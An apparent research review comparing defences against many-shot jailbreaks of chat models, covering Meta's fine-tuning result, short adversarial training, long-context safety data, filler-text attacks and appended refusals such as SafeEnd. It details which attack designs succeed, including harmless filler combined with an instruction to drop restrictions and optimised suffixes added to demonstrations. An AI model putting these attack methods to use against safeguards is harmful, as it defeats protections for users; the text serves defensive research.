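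They suggest that if the defence did weaken in longer prompts, training on longer attacks might fix it. That is plausible, but the developer would have to train on longer attacks each time the context window grew.

A better test would be to train one copy of a model on attacks with up to 50 demonstrations and another on attacks with up to 500, then count both models' harmful answers to attacks with 500. If the two did equally well, training on short attacks would be enough, at least against attacks up to that length. Llama 3.1 8B has a large enough context window for this test.

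### Meta's result at 256 demonstrations

Meta has reported success against much longer attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model behaves safely after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, the same basic idea as the targeted training in the other two experiments. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the violation rate (how often the model gives an unsafe answer), "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks". It also reports "little to no impact" on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

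Meta's claim conflicts with Anthropic's pessimism about fine-tuning, but Meta doesn't disclose how many demonstrations the training examples contained, how many examples there were, or the violation rate before training. If the training attacks were short, Meta's result would be the best evidence so far that protection carries over to long ones. If they also had 256 demonstrations, the result would show only that training works at the lengths it covers.

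Meta tested the mitigation with made-up chat histories of unsafe requests and answers, each ending with a request unrelated to the earlier ones. The published results are for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The benchmark is internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the numbers.

Meta did not measure false refusals on the many-shot test, where over-refusal is most likely, because it had no set of harmless requests to place after the unsafe demonstrations. It nevertheless describes the 405B model as better than one competitor on both violations and false refusals across both long-context tests. The false-refusal comparison can only come from the other test, in which the model answers questions about long documents.

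### Why the released 8B model still failed

In later tests, attacks with far fewer than 256 demonstrations often succeeded against the released Llama 3.1 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery found that, before they fine-tuned it, the model failed to refuse nearly half of one set of harmful requests after 48 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also jailbroke it.

Model size could explain the difference. Meta says it fine-tuned its "models", so the 8B version probably received some of the same training, but the many-shot results cover only the 405B version. Meta also found that smaller models need a larger share of safety data and struggle more to balance violations against false refusals. Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to learn harmful behaviour from demonstrations faster, which seems to suggest that they would be more vulnerable. But a model that learns quickly from an attack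 may also be better at learning to recognise one. Meta has released the 405B model's weights, so outside researchers can run the same prompts on both sizes.

The choice of final request may also matter. Meta's final request was unrelated to the demonstrations, while Ackerman and Panickssery drew both from the same dataset. Claude 2.0 was harder to jailbreak on most subjects when none of the demonstrations covered the subject of the final request. Meta's attack may therefore have been weaker than one would expect from 256 demonstrations.

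The type of harm probably explains the worst result, in which the untuned 8B model insulted users almost every time. Meta's list of hazards for Llama Guard 3, its safety classifier, includes hate, violent crime and privacy, but not ordinary rudeness. If the safety training followed a similar list, it may never have included examples of refusing to copy insults. Such an omission can't explain the failures on harmful requests.

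Prompt format is a less likely explanation. Meta describes its test as a chat history, which suggests that it used genuine role tags, and the small model did badly in that format.

Different judges could account for some of the gap. Ackerman and Panickssery asked their judges whether an answer went against "typical LLM safety post-training", which is broader than a fixed list of violations. But the same judges approved nearly all of the untuned model's answers when the prompt had no demonstrations. A strict judge might lower scores at every prompt length, but strictness alone wouldn't make them drop so much as prompts get longer.

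Model size and the choice of final request seem the most promising explanations, and Meta's result could be correct under either for the 405B model on Meta's own test. But neither is a reason to assume that every Llama 3.1 model resists every many-shot attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports successful attacks on Llama models using repeated safe examples, a method that Meta's description of its test does not mention.

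Meta's testers also found that a model could have difficulty recovering once it had begun to write violating content, and they expected to see more of this as context windows grew. This doesn't contradict the many-shot result, because it concerns gradual escalation, in which the model writes the harmful replies itself. But a developer can't assume that a defense that works against made-up histories will work in long conversations generally.

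### A theorem about short training and long attacks

The clearest argument for training on short attacks comes from research on a different jailbreak, the adversarial suffix, which is a string of tokens that a computer optimises to make a model comply with the request it follows. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to respond safely to the attacks found. Long suffixes take more time and memory to optimise, so the researchers wanted to know how short the training suffixes could be.

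They proved their theorem for a very simple model that solves linear regression problems from examples. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and its correct label y, where y = w · x and the weights w are hidden. The model has to predict the label of a new input. An attacker adds M more pairs and may shift each of their inputs by a distance of up to ε. With a few further assumptions, the model's average error under attack is at most

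O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of dimensions of each input, and M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered pairs in training and testing. The symbol O means "at most a constant multiple of".

Only the last term depends on the attack's length, and it stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. So if attacks become 100 times as long, the training attacks need to be only 10 times as long. The theorem does not give a safe training length, because the constants are unknown.

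The formula for the trained model shows where the protection comes from. When the input dimensions are independent and have variance one, the model multiplies its estimate from the examples by

s = 1 / [1 + (d + 1)/(N + M_train) + ε² · d · M_train²/(N + M_train)²]

When s is near one, the model barely discounts the examples. Longer training attacks make s smaller, so the model relies on the examples less. When attacks are short compared with the prompt but the last term in the brackets still dominates, s is roughly proportional to 1/M_train². The squared error that an attack causes grows with s² · M_test², which gives the ratio in the theorem.

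This protection is not what a developer wants, because the model resists bad examples by learning less from all examples. With d = 10, N = 100, M_train = 20 and ε² = 10, s falls to 0.26, compared with 0.92 for the same prompt length without adversarial training. The model's predictions on clean examples would be about a quarter of the correct size. Anil and colleagues feared this damage to in-context learning.

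The bound is too loose to rule out a useless model. In this simplified case it is never below 2d, but a model that ignored every example and always answered zero would have an average error of only d/2. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the bound grows with attack length than for judging whether the trained model is good.

Its other assumptions also make it very unlike a chat model. The simple model has a single layer of attention without the usual nonlinear step. Training starts from specially chosen weights, runs for an unlimited time, and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The result also assumes that the attack's length is at most a constant multiple of the clean prompt's length.

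### Testing the idea on real models

Fu and colleagues also ran adversarial training on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

Training with 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against suffixes six times as long. For practical purposes, this result is better evidence than the theorem, because the researchers tested real language models and judged the answers the models wrote. Training took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and about 20 hours with 50-token ones.

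For the attack method used in training, the success rate rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This supports the idea that success depends on test length relative to training length, but it doesn't show that the square root is the right form. Any ratio that rises with test length and falls with training length would probably correlate with success too.

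Results against other attack methods were mixed. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was essentially zero for one suffix attack not used in training, although training still held that attack's success rate to no more than 50%. PAIR rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. Training with 20-token suffixes cut its success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. Training on longer attacks helps only if the new attack's strength comes from its length.

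The trained models also became somewhat less useful, though in a comparison of answer quality they remained roughly level with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The loss seems much smaller than the theorem's simple model would suggest.

### Why a suffix is not a series of demonstrations

The longest suffix in these tests had 120 tokens, which is shorter than the average question-and-answer pair in Ackerman and Panickssery's data. A long suffix attack is therefore much shorter than a long many-shot attack.

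Suffixes and demonstrations also work differently. A computer chooses each token of a suffix for its effect on the model, and the result may mean nothing to a person. Demonstrations are readable text, and no single one has to be effective because each adds to the evidence that the assistant in this conversation complies. A model could learn to ignore strange strings at the end of a request without learning to resist that evidence.

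The theorem's assumptions don't fit many-shot jailbreaks, although its setting looks closer to one than the experiments do because its attacker alters examples. That attacker shifts only the inputs and leaves the labels correct, whereas in a many-shot jailbreak the questions can be ordinary and the harmful lesson is in the answers. The theorem also assumes that the attack isn't much longer than the clean prompt, which fails here because the prompt contains almost nothing except the attack.

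Attackers can combine many-shot demonstrations with an optimised suffix, and a suffix optimised on short prompts can remain effective in longer ones if the short prompts include demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found that a suffix optimised without demonstrations lost much of its effect in longer prompts. When they optimised one on prompts with ten demonstrations and added it only to the final question, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of demonstrations, at least up to 30. Tests of a defence trained on short attacks should therefore also include long prompts with a suffix optimised for them.

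### Training at 32,000 tokens and testing at 128,000

The closest open test with long prompts is *LongSafety* (2024). Huang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six models on safe answers to long prompts, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and then tested them at limits of 64,000 and 128,000. One of the ten test tasks is a many-shot jailbreak, while others involve, for example, harmful passages hidden in documents. The table shows how much training increased the rate at which the models chose the safe response, in percentage points.

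| Model | 32,000-token limit | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Five of the six models kept most or all of their gain at the longer limits. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, the model Ackerman and Panickssery used. Its last gain of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance, given that there were only about 1,000 test questions.

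These results are encouraging, but the prompts may have been much shorter than the longer limits allowed. They averaged 41,900 tokens, and at the 32,000 limit the researchers removed the middle of longer ones. If the other settings only raised the limit, most prompts would have been far shorter than 128,000 tokens, which would also explain why the scores at the two longer limits are so similar.

The test was also multiple choice, so the models picked a letter instead of writing an answer. This format interrupts the pattern that the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak set up, so a model might choose the safe option and still continue the pattern when asked an ordinary question. The scores at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens combine all ten tasks, so they can't show how the models did on the many-shot task.

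The researchers also tested whether the training prompts needed to be long. They kept the questions and safe answers but removed the long text around them. For each of two models, they trained one copy on the shortened examples and another on the originals, adding the same general long-context data to both.

| Model | Before training | Shortened examples | Original long examples |
|---|---|---|---|
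| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers can't make models safe in long prompts just by combining short safety examples with general long-context training. The original examples worked better than the shortened ones, but the shortened ones still produced over 60% of the improvement on both models. Two standard sets of short safety data did much worse, changing scores by between −0.6 and 3.2 points, so the choice of questions and answers seems to have mattered at least as much as the length of the training prompts.

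## Long prompts filled with harmless or repeated text

Targeted fine-tuning solves only part of the problem if long prompts without harmful answers can also weaken refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude that prompt length matters most, and that harmless, repeated or meaningless filler can work as well as harmful demonstrations. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they never tested harmless filler without a second jailbreak.

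### How the filler tests worked

Kim and colleagues tested eight open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro, on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with one of 50 harmful requests. They chose requests that models refused when the only other text in the prompt was a plain instruction to be helpful.

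The researchers first compared three versions of the instruction: a plain one, an override instruction telling the model to drop its restrictions, and a published jailbreak. They used the override instruction in all their experiments on filler. These experiments varied the number of demonstrations in a given length, their topic, and whether they were harmful, harmless or an equal mix. Some prompts repeated a single question and answer. Others contained essays, or meaningless placeholder Latin, set out either as prose or as questions and answers.

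With the plain instruction, they tested only harmful demonstrations. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 4% of requests after 256 demonstrations and 78% after 512. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 10% to 92% over the same doubling, which lengthened the prompt from about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Meta's test of Llama 3.1 405B stopped at 256 demonstrations, so Meta could have been right about that length and still have missed a failure at 512.

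Under the plain instruction, Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answers once the prompt contained any demonstrations, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery got harmful answers to nearly half of one question set with 48 demonstrations. The speaker labels may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used ordinary words as labels, and Ackerman and Panickssery found that this model resisted imitation tags almost completely. Kim and colleagues also saw the NLL of harmful answers fall steadily on the 8B model while the attack's success rate stayed near zero, which is more evidence that a falling NLL curve need not mean a more compliant model.

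### What each kind of filler did

The table gives attack success rates for two Llama 3.1 models, always with the override instruction. Without filler, the rates were about 3% for the 70B model and 2% for the 8B model.

| Filler | 70B, 8,000 tokens | 70B, 64,000 | 70B, 128,000 | 8B, 8,000 | 8B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | 2% | 4% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | 21% | 1% | 79% | 33% | 0% |
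| Varied harmless demonstrations | 45% | 0% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| One harmless demonstration, repeated | 68% | 21% | 85% | 36% | 1% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 2% | 2% | 68% | 2% | 0% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 47% | 0% | 76% | 28% | 4% |
| Essays | 91% | 17% | 15% | 44% | 0% |
| Meaningless prose | 56% | 29% | 95% | 21% | 5% |

Harmless filler made the override instruction more effective. Adding 8,000 tokens of essays raised its success rate on the 70B model from 3% to 91%. The prompt contained no harmful examples, so a filter for harmful demonstrations would have let it through.

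Length seems less likely to be the main cause. At 8,000 tokens, the 70B model's rates ranged from 2% to 91% depending on the filler. In most rows, the rate falls at 64,000 tokens and then rebounds, and the 8B model refused nearly everything at the full length. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating one harmless demonstration 512 times cut the success rate from 13% to 3%.

The number of demonstrations also matters, at least for mid-length prompts. Kim and colleagues filled prompts of the same length with either a few long demonstrations or many short ones. On the 70B model at 8,000 tokens, eight long demonstrations succeeded 6% of the time, 32 medium ones 2%, and 128 short ones 68%. The three success rates converged only at 128,000 tokens, where they were all between 80% and 88%.

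Llama models were more vulnerable to harmless demonstrations than to harmful ones when prompts were short. At full length, however, the 70B model complied 33% of the time after varied harmless demonstrations and 85% after harmful ones, which contradicts their claim that Llama models were consistently more vulnerable to harmless demonstrations.

Prompt length cannot explain the oddest result. One harmless demonstration, about 250 tokens long, raised the 70B model's rate from 3% to 83%, while one harmful demonstration raised it to 47% and one meaningless pair to only 4.5%. Perhaps an ordinary answered question made the override instruction look less like an attack, though nobody has tested that. Without such an instruction, a harmless exchange may have the opposite effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one answered harmless turn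 lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models tested.

Topic made little difference to the overall shape of the curves, and mixing harmful subjects had no consistent advantage over using one. Anthropic's study, by Anil and colleagues, had instead found that diversity helped the attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the demonstrations may explain the disagreement, because theirs came mostly from public datasets, while Anthropic used new ones written by a model without safety training.

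Their use of GPT-4o as a judge adds some uncertainty. They asked it mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a reply that agreed to help and then lapsed into nonsense could have counted as a success. Nonsense is most likely near the limit of the context window, where the rebound occurred. The judge was 96% accurate on 500 sampled questions and answers, but these came from existing datasets, so the check is weak evidence of its accuracy on replies to very long prompts.

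### What three explanations predict

If many-shot jailbreaks work only by imitation, essays should have no effect, because they contain no assistant to imitate. Harmless questions and answers should have little effect. Under the Bayesian law, a safe assistant and a harmful one would both answer a harmless question, so P₊ and P₋ are equal and the odds stay at the prior. In Zhang and colleagues' version, harmless demonstrations are instead evidence for the safe task and should strengthen refusals.

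A purely Bayesian account fails here, although it may still describe what harmful demonstrations do. If a safe assistant occasionally refuses a question, a long run of answers without a refusal is weak evidence for the harmful task. With one refusal in 20 questions, 64 answers in a row multiply the odds of the harmful task by (1/0.95)^64, or about 27. But a single answer multiplies them by only 1.05, and the jump from 3% to 83% after one harmless demonstration requires a factor of about 160. The law also cannot produce a curve that rises, falls and rises again, because each further demonstration of the same kind moves the odds in the same direction.

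Dilution is the idea that the request, or the instructions about safety, get lost among other text. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read, in proportion to the exponential of each token's relevance score. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each getting 100 times as much attention as a filler token. With N filler tokens, the request's share is

2,000 / (2,000 + N)

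which is 20% for 8,000 tokens of filler and 1.5% for 128,000. If refusals depend on that share, any filler should weaken them, and more filler should weaken them further. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) offers some support from inside models, where the signal associated with refusal weakened as harmless reasoning text grew.

Most of Kim and colleagues' results don't show the steady decline that dilution predicts. Their request came last, right before the answer, where a model is least likely to overlook it. The override instruction came first, so it should have been diluted, which may be why the attack got weaker at middle lengths.

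The remaining explanation is that safety training never covered such long prompts. If so, a model's refusals should be normal up to some length and erratic beyond it, regardless of the filler's content, and they could become more or less frequent. Developers do train mostly on short text. According to *LongPO* (2025), long-context data made up 0.1% of the data Meta used to align Llama 3.1. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), which extended a model's context window to four million tokens, did no safety training.

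The rebound fits this account well, because the 70B model's success rate rose between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens with seven of the eight fillers. But the account can't explain the effect of 8,000 tokens of essays, let alone a single demonstration.

Tests of ordinary abilities suggest that dilution and unfamiliar lengths are separate problems. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the filler so that Llama and Mistral models could read only the evidence and the question, at their original distance from each other. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, even with no filler competing for attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives length a smaller role and attributes most of the loss in finding information to rival statements in the text. Neither paper measured refusals.

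### Long prompts without an override instruction

A cleaner test is to bury a plainly harmful request in a long prompt without any other jailbreak. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran this test as a control for a different attack. They placed each of 100 harmful requests word for word inside a longer text and ended with a neutral question about it. Across 15 models, the average safety rate was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

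Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of that loss. It fell from 100% to 55%, while the other 14 models still averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models tested stayed at 100%. An answer counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request, so an incomplete attempt to comply would have counted as safe. Even so, these results are good evidence that long text alone does not stop most recent models from refusing explicit requests, at least up to 64,000 tokens.

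Results for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are less consistent. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens and measured how often four models refused. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this set-up. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its context window.

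Refusals would be expected to rise in some models and fall in others at lengths that training never covered, and this pattern counts against a simple version of dilution. But fewer refusals did not mean that more harmful tasks were completed. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens on both harmless and harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the new refusals in other models were also unrelated to safety training. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, as it does in a many-shot prompt.

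Many studies of long conversations report larger falls in safety, but the user in these studies keeps pushing the model to comply. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of unsafe compliance rose from 5% after one turn to 22% over the full conversation. When the simulated user could not see the model's replies and adapt to them, the rate was 11%. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) warns that its results do not isolate accumulated context as the cause.

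### Rules in the prompt are easier to lose

The evidence for dilution is stronger when the safety rule is part of the prompt. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models formatting rules early in a debugging session and checked whether the models still followed them later. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but it still included a required incident number every time.

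About half of the trials added roughly 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools. For two other models, Gamage replaced these descriptions with neutral ones that were at least as long. The content of the original descriptions, not their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the damage. This is one of the few agent experiments to separate the effects of content and length. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords should decay in the same way as a ban on bullet points, but tested only bans of the bullet-point kind, and safety training reinforces many bans of the password kind.

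*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested real safety rules in long, harmless histories. GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when the rule was explicit, but the rate was 12.4 percentage points lower when it had to recover the rule from the history. Both conditions had long histories, so the gap measures how much having to find the rule reduced safe completion.

Some agents save space by replacing old messages with a summary, which can leave out a rule entirely. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that this mostly affected an organisation's own policies, such as a ban on external email. Norms the model followed without being told, such as refusing to leak secret keys, largely survived. Fine-tuning therefore has an advantage over any rule in the prompt, because it does not depend on text that a long conversation can push out of the context window.

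### Does safety on short prompts predict safety on long ones?

Two projects share the name *LongSafety*. One is Huang and colleagues' training set, which improved safety on inputs longer than those used in training. The other is a benchmark by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, each first with a related document (5,424 words on average) and then alone.

All 16 models were less safe with the document. The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a model passed the long version only if it answered safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. The last column below shows the short rate squared, which is the score this rule would give if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent. Answers to the same instruction usually agree, so the rule probably lowers scores by less than this.

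| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Short rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The stricter rule could account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's fall, but not for Llama-3.1-8B's. Across all 16 models, safety scores on short prompts predict scores on long ones fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, mostly because the commercial models are safer on both tests. Among the eight open models the correlation is only about 0.1, and Llama-3.1-8B comes second on short prompts and seventh on long ones. A developer who fine-tunes an open model can't rely on a safety test with short prompts to choose the safest version for long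 documents.

Lu and colleagues picked these documents to match the risky subject, so the text was not neutral. In a smaller test on four models, they compared the related documents with unrelated documents and random words of the same length. Safety was lowest with the related documents, although the difference was small for the Llama models. When they varied the length, the safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed, while those of the Llama 3.1 models kept falling. For the GPT models, the subject of the text seems to matter more than its length, while for the Llama models, length alone seems to reduce safety somewhat.

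### What long-context safety training changed

Huang and colleagues' training set includes harmful or misleading questions that follow a long harmless text, the case that targeted fine-tuning leaves out. All six models improved on test questions of this kind, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, going from 36.5% to 62.2% safe choices, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 57.0% to 63.4%. After training, both still chose an unsafe or unhelpful option more than a third of the time.

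The gains were less consistent when only part of the text was harmful. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on questions with partly harmful text, although it improved by 14 points when all the text was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 12 points on types of task absent from its training and by less than one point on types it had trained on, so memorising the tasks does not fully explain the benefit.

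Training did little harm to the models' other abilities and also improved safety on short prompts. Most of the benefit came within 400 steps of eight examples each, or about 3,200 examples, fewer than Ackerman and Panickssery used. But the test was multiple choice, and none of the prompts paired harmless filler with an override instruction, the combination that took Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 91%.

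Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, and their results suggest why this combination needs its own training examples. The tuned model resisted harmful demonstrations better than the base model did, but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison whether safety training caused the new weakness. Still, resistance to harmful demonstrations can improve while resistance to harmless filler gets worse, and a developer who tests only with harmful demonstrations would miss the decline.

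## A warning or refusal added to the prompt, compared with retraining

An operator who can't retrain a model can still add text to each prompt. In published tests, some added text has stopped many-shot jailbreaks better than fine-tuning has. But those tests left out the fine-tuning designed for this attack, and the strongest result comes from a set-up that is hard to interpret.

### Refusals and warnings against 205 demonstrations

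Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added prompt text on Claude 2.0. For the first, they recorded Claude's refusals to 20 extra harmful questions and put these question-and-refusal pairs at the front of every prompt. For the second, a pair of warnings, they told Claude in an opening paragraph that the coming question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless. After the question, they added a one-line reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles.

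With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

Against undefended Claude 2.0, the attack succeeded about 59% of the time with 205 demonstrations, 46% with 128 and 2% with 16, averaged over the four categories of request. The 20 refusals therefore reduced the success rate roughly as much as removing 40 harmful demonstrations would, or two per refusal. Anil and colleagues note that more refusals might work better, but that a defence that has to grow with the attack is impractical. With the warnings, an attack using 205 demonstrations succeeded about as rarely as one using 16 against the undefended model.

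(The paper's main text describes this as a test on deception requests, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is close to the overall average and well below the 73% for deception.)

A rate of 2% is about five answers out of 256, and the judge was wrong about 2% of the time, so the true rate is uncertain. The researchers reported success rates for the warnings but no NLL curves, so readers can't tell whether the slope changed or whether the warnings would hold in longer prompts. If the warnings only delayed the attack, so that it always needed 13 times as many demonstrations, its success rate would return to 61% at about 2,600 demonstrations. At the average length in this experiment, that many demonstrations would take about 900,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window.

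The fall from 61% to 2% came from the warning text. The researchers put the same warnings around every attack, and the appendix describes no classifier. People often credit one, probably because Anil and colleagues' 2024 announcement attributed the fall to methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt". A finished product might well use a classifier to decide which prompts need a warning, but this experiment didn't test one.

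The two defences also differed in position, so the experiment does not show that warnings work better than refusals in general. The refusals came only before the attack, while one of the two warnings came after the question, right before Claude's answer. The researchers did not test either warning alone.

### Fine-tuning on short conversations

Chen and colleagues directly compared adding text to the prompt with fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against attacks with 32 demonstrations. The harmful requests came from two public sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

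| Defence | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 32.0% |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| Ten refusals in the prompt | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Goal prioritisation (ranks five candidate answers) | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| SafeEnd (one refusal after the question) | 4.2% | 4.5% |

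The ten refusals affected Llama about as little as Anil and colleagues' 20 refusals affected Claude. The filter unsurprisingly did poorly, because many-shot prompts are fluent text.

Neither of the two fine-tuning methods trains on many-shot prompts. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) searches through possible conversations of up to five turns for ones that end in a harmful answer. It then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a safer reply, both at the final turn and at earlier turns that often led to a harmful answer later, even if the reply at that point was harmless.

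*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacking model and a target model in alternation for three rounds. The two models' conversations last up to five turns. The reward for each of the target's replies depends on how the conversation ends, so the target learns to avoid replies that make a harmful answer more likely later. Each round uses 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

In both kinds of training, the attacker approaches the harmful request step by step and the model writes its own replies. A many-shot prompt instead contains dozens of harmful answers that the model never wrote. Both methods still cut the attack's success by more than half, so some of what a model learns from one kind of misleading context evidently carries over to another. But at least a quarter of the attacks still worked. Chen and colleagues compare these methods only at 32 demonstrations, so it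 isn't known whether the training flattened the curve or just raised it.

Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE on two models, two sets of requests and four attacks. Across all sixteen combinations, MTSA left between 40% and 45% of the original success rate, and MUSE left between 36% and 41%. Two of the attacks were real conversations: Crescendo, which escalates gradually, and X-teaming, in which other language models write the attacker's messages. The narrow ranges are odd because both methods should have done best against these two attacks, which resemble the training data.

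The results in the original MUSE paper vary much more. Yan and colleagues cut the success rate of one conversational attack on Llama-3-8B from 14% to 1%, but that of an attack that disguises requests as computer code only from 27.5% to 26%. Perhaps the training in Chen and colleagues' experiments made models more cautious in general, largely regardless of the form of the attack. Even so, such uniform effects are surprising, and an outside replication would be valuable.

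The comparison also leaves out the most relevant kind of fine-tuning, which is training on many-shot prompts. When Ackerman and Panickssery trained the same Llama model this way, it failed on only 1–2% of requests from two harmful sets after 48 demonstrations, against 4.2% for SafeEnd. The questions and judges differed, so these figures don't establish which defense is better. Chen and colleagues' results show only that one appended refusal did better than two methods trained for other attacks.

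### One refusal after the question

SafeEnd adds a single question and answer to the prompt, after the user's final question. The added question is a one-line request for help getting past security checks, and the answer is a short refusal. Chen and colleagues use the same pair for every model and attack.

The pair comes from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a paper by an overlapping team on models whose safety training was undone by harmful fine-tuning. It reports that further fine-tuning on a single safety example can restore the lost behaviour, however many harmful examples caused the damage. Chen and colleagues regard a many-shot prompt as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, so they argue that a single refusal in the prompt should work the same way. But the earlier result supports SafeEnd only if reading an example has the same effect as training on it, which is the disputed part of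 their theory.

SafeEnd's success depends almost entirely on where the refusal goes. These are the attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B with the same refusal in different places:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
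| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| After the user's question | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Warnings may have done so much better than refusals on Claude 2.0 because they include a reminder after the question. If text near the end of a prompt has the most influence, that reminder could have produced most of the warning's effect.

To explain this result, both of the main theories of why many-shot jailbreaks work would need an extra assumption that recent text counts for more. In the simplest Bayesian account, a refusal is equally strong evidence for the safe task wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues' own formula adds up the effects of the examples, so their order does not matter.

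In Llama and Qwen, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal that comes after the harmful request therefore can't change how the model has already represented the request. It can only affect what the model writes next. This is a further problem with their explanation of SafeEnd, in which the refusal counteracts the drift in the model's activations at the request.

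### Which question is the model answering?

A chat model normally replies to the last thing the user asked. With SafeEnd, the last question in the prompt is the added one about security checks, and it already has an answer. The model might go back to the user's question and refuse it, as intended. It might also continue from the added refusal, or write something unrelated to the user's request. Llama Guard 3 checks only whether an answer is unsafe, so all of these would count as successes for the defence.

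Chen and colleagues give the order of the parts but don't explain how they mark the added pair, for instance whether it sits inside the user's message or has its own role tags. The marking could change the model's behaviour a lot.

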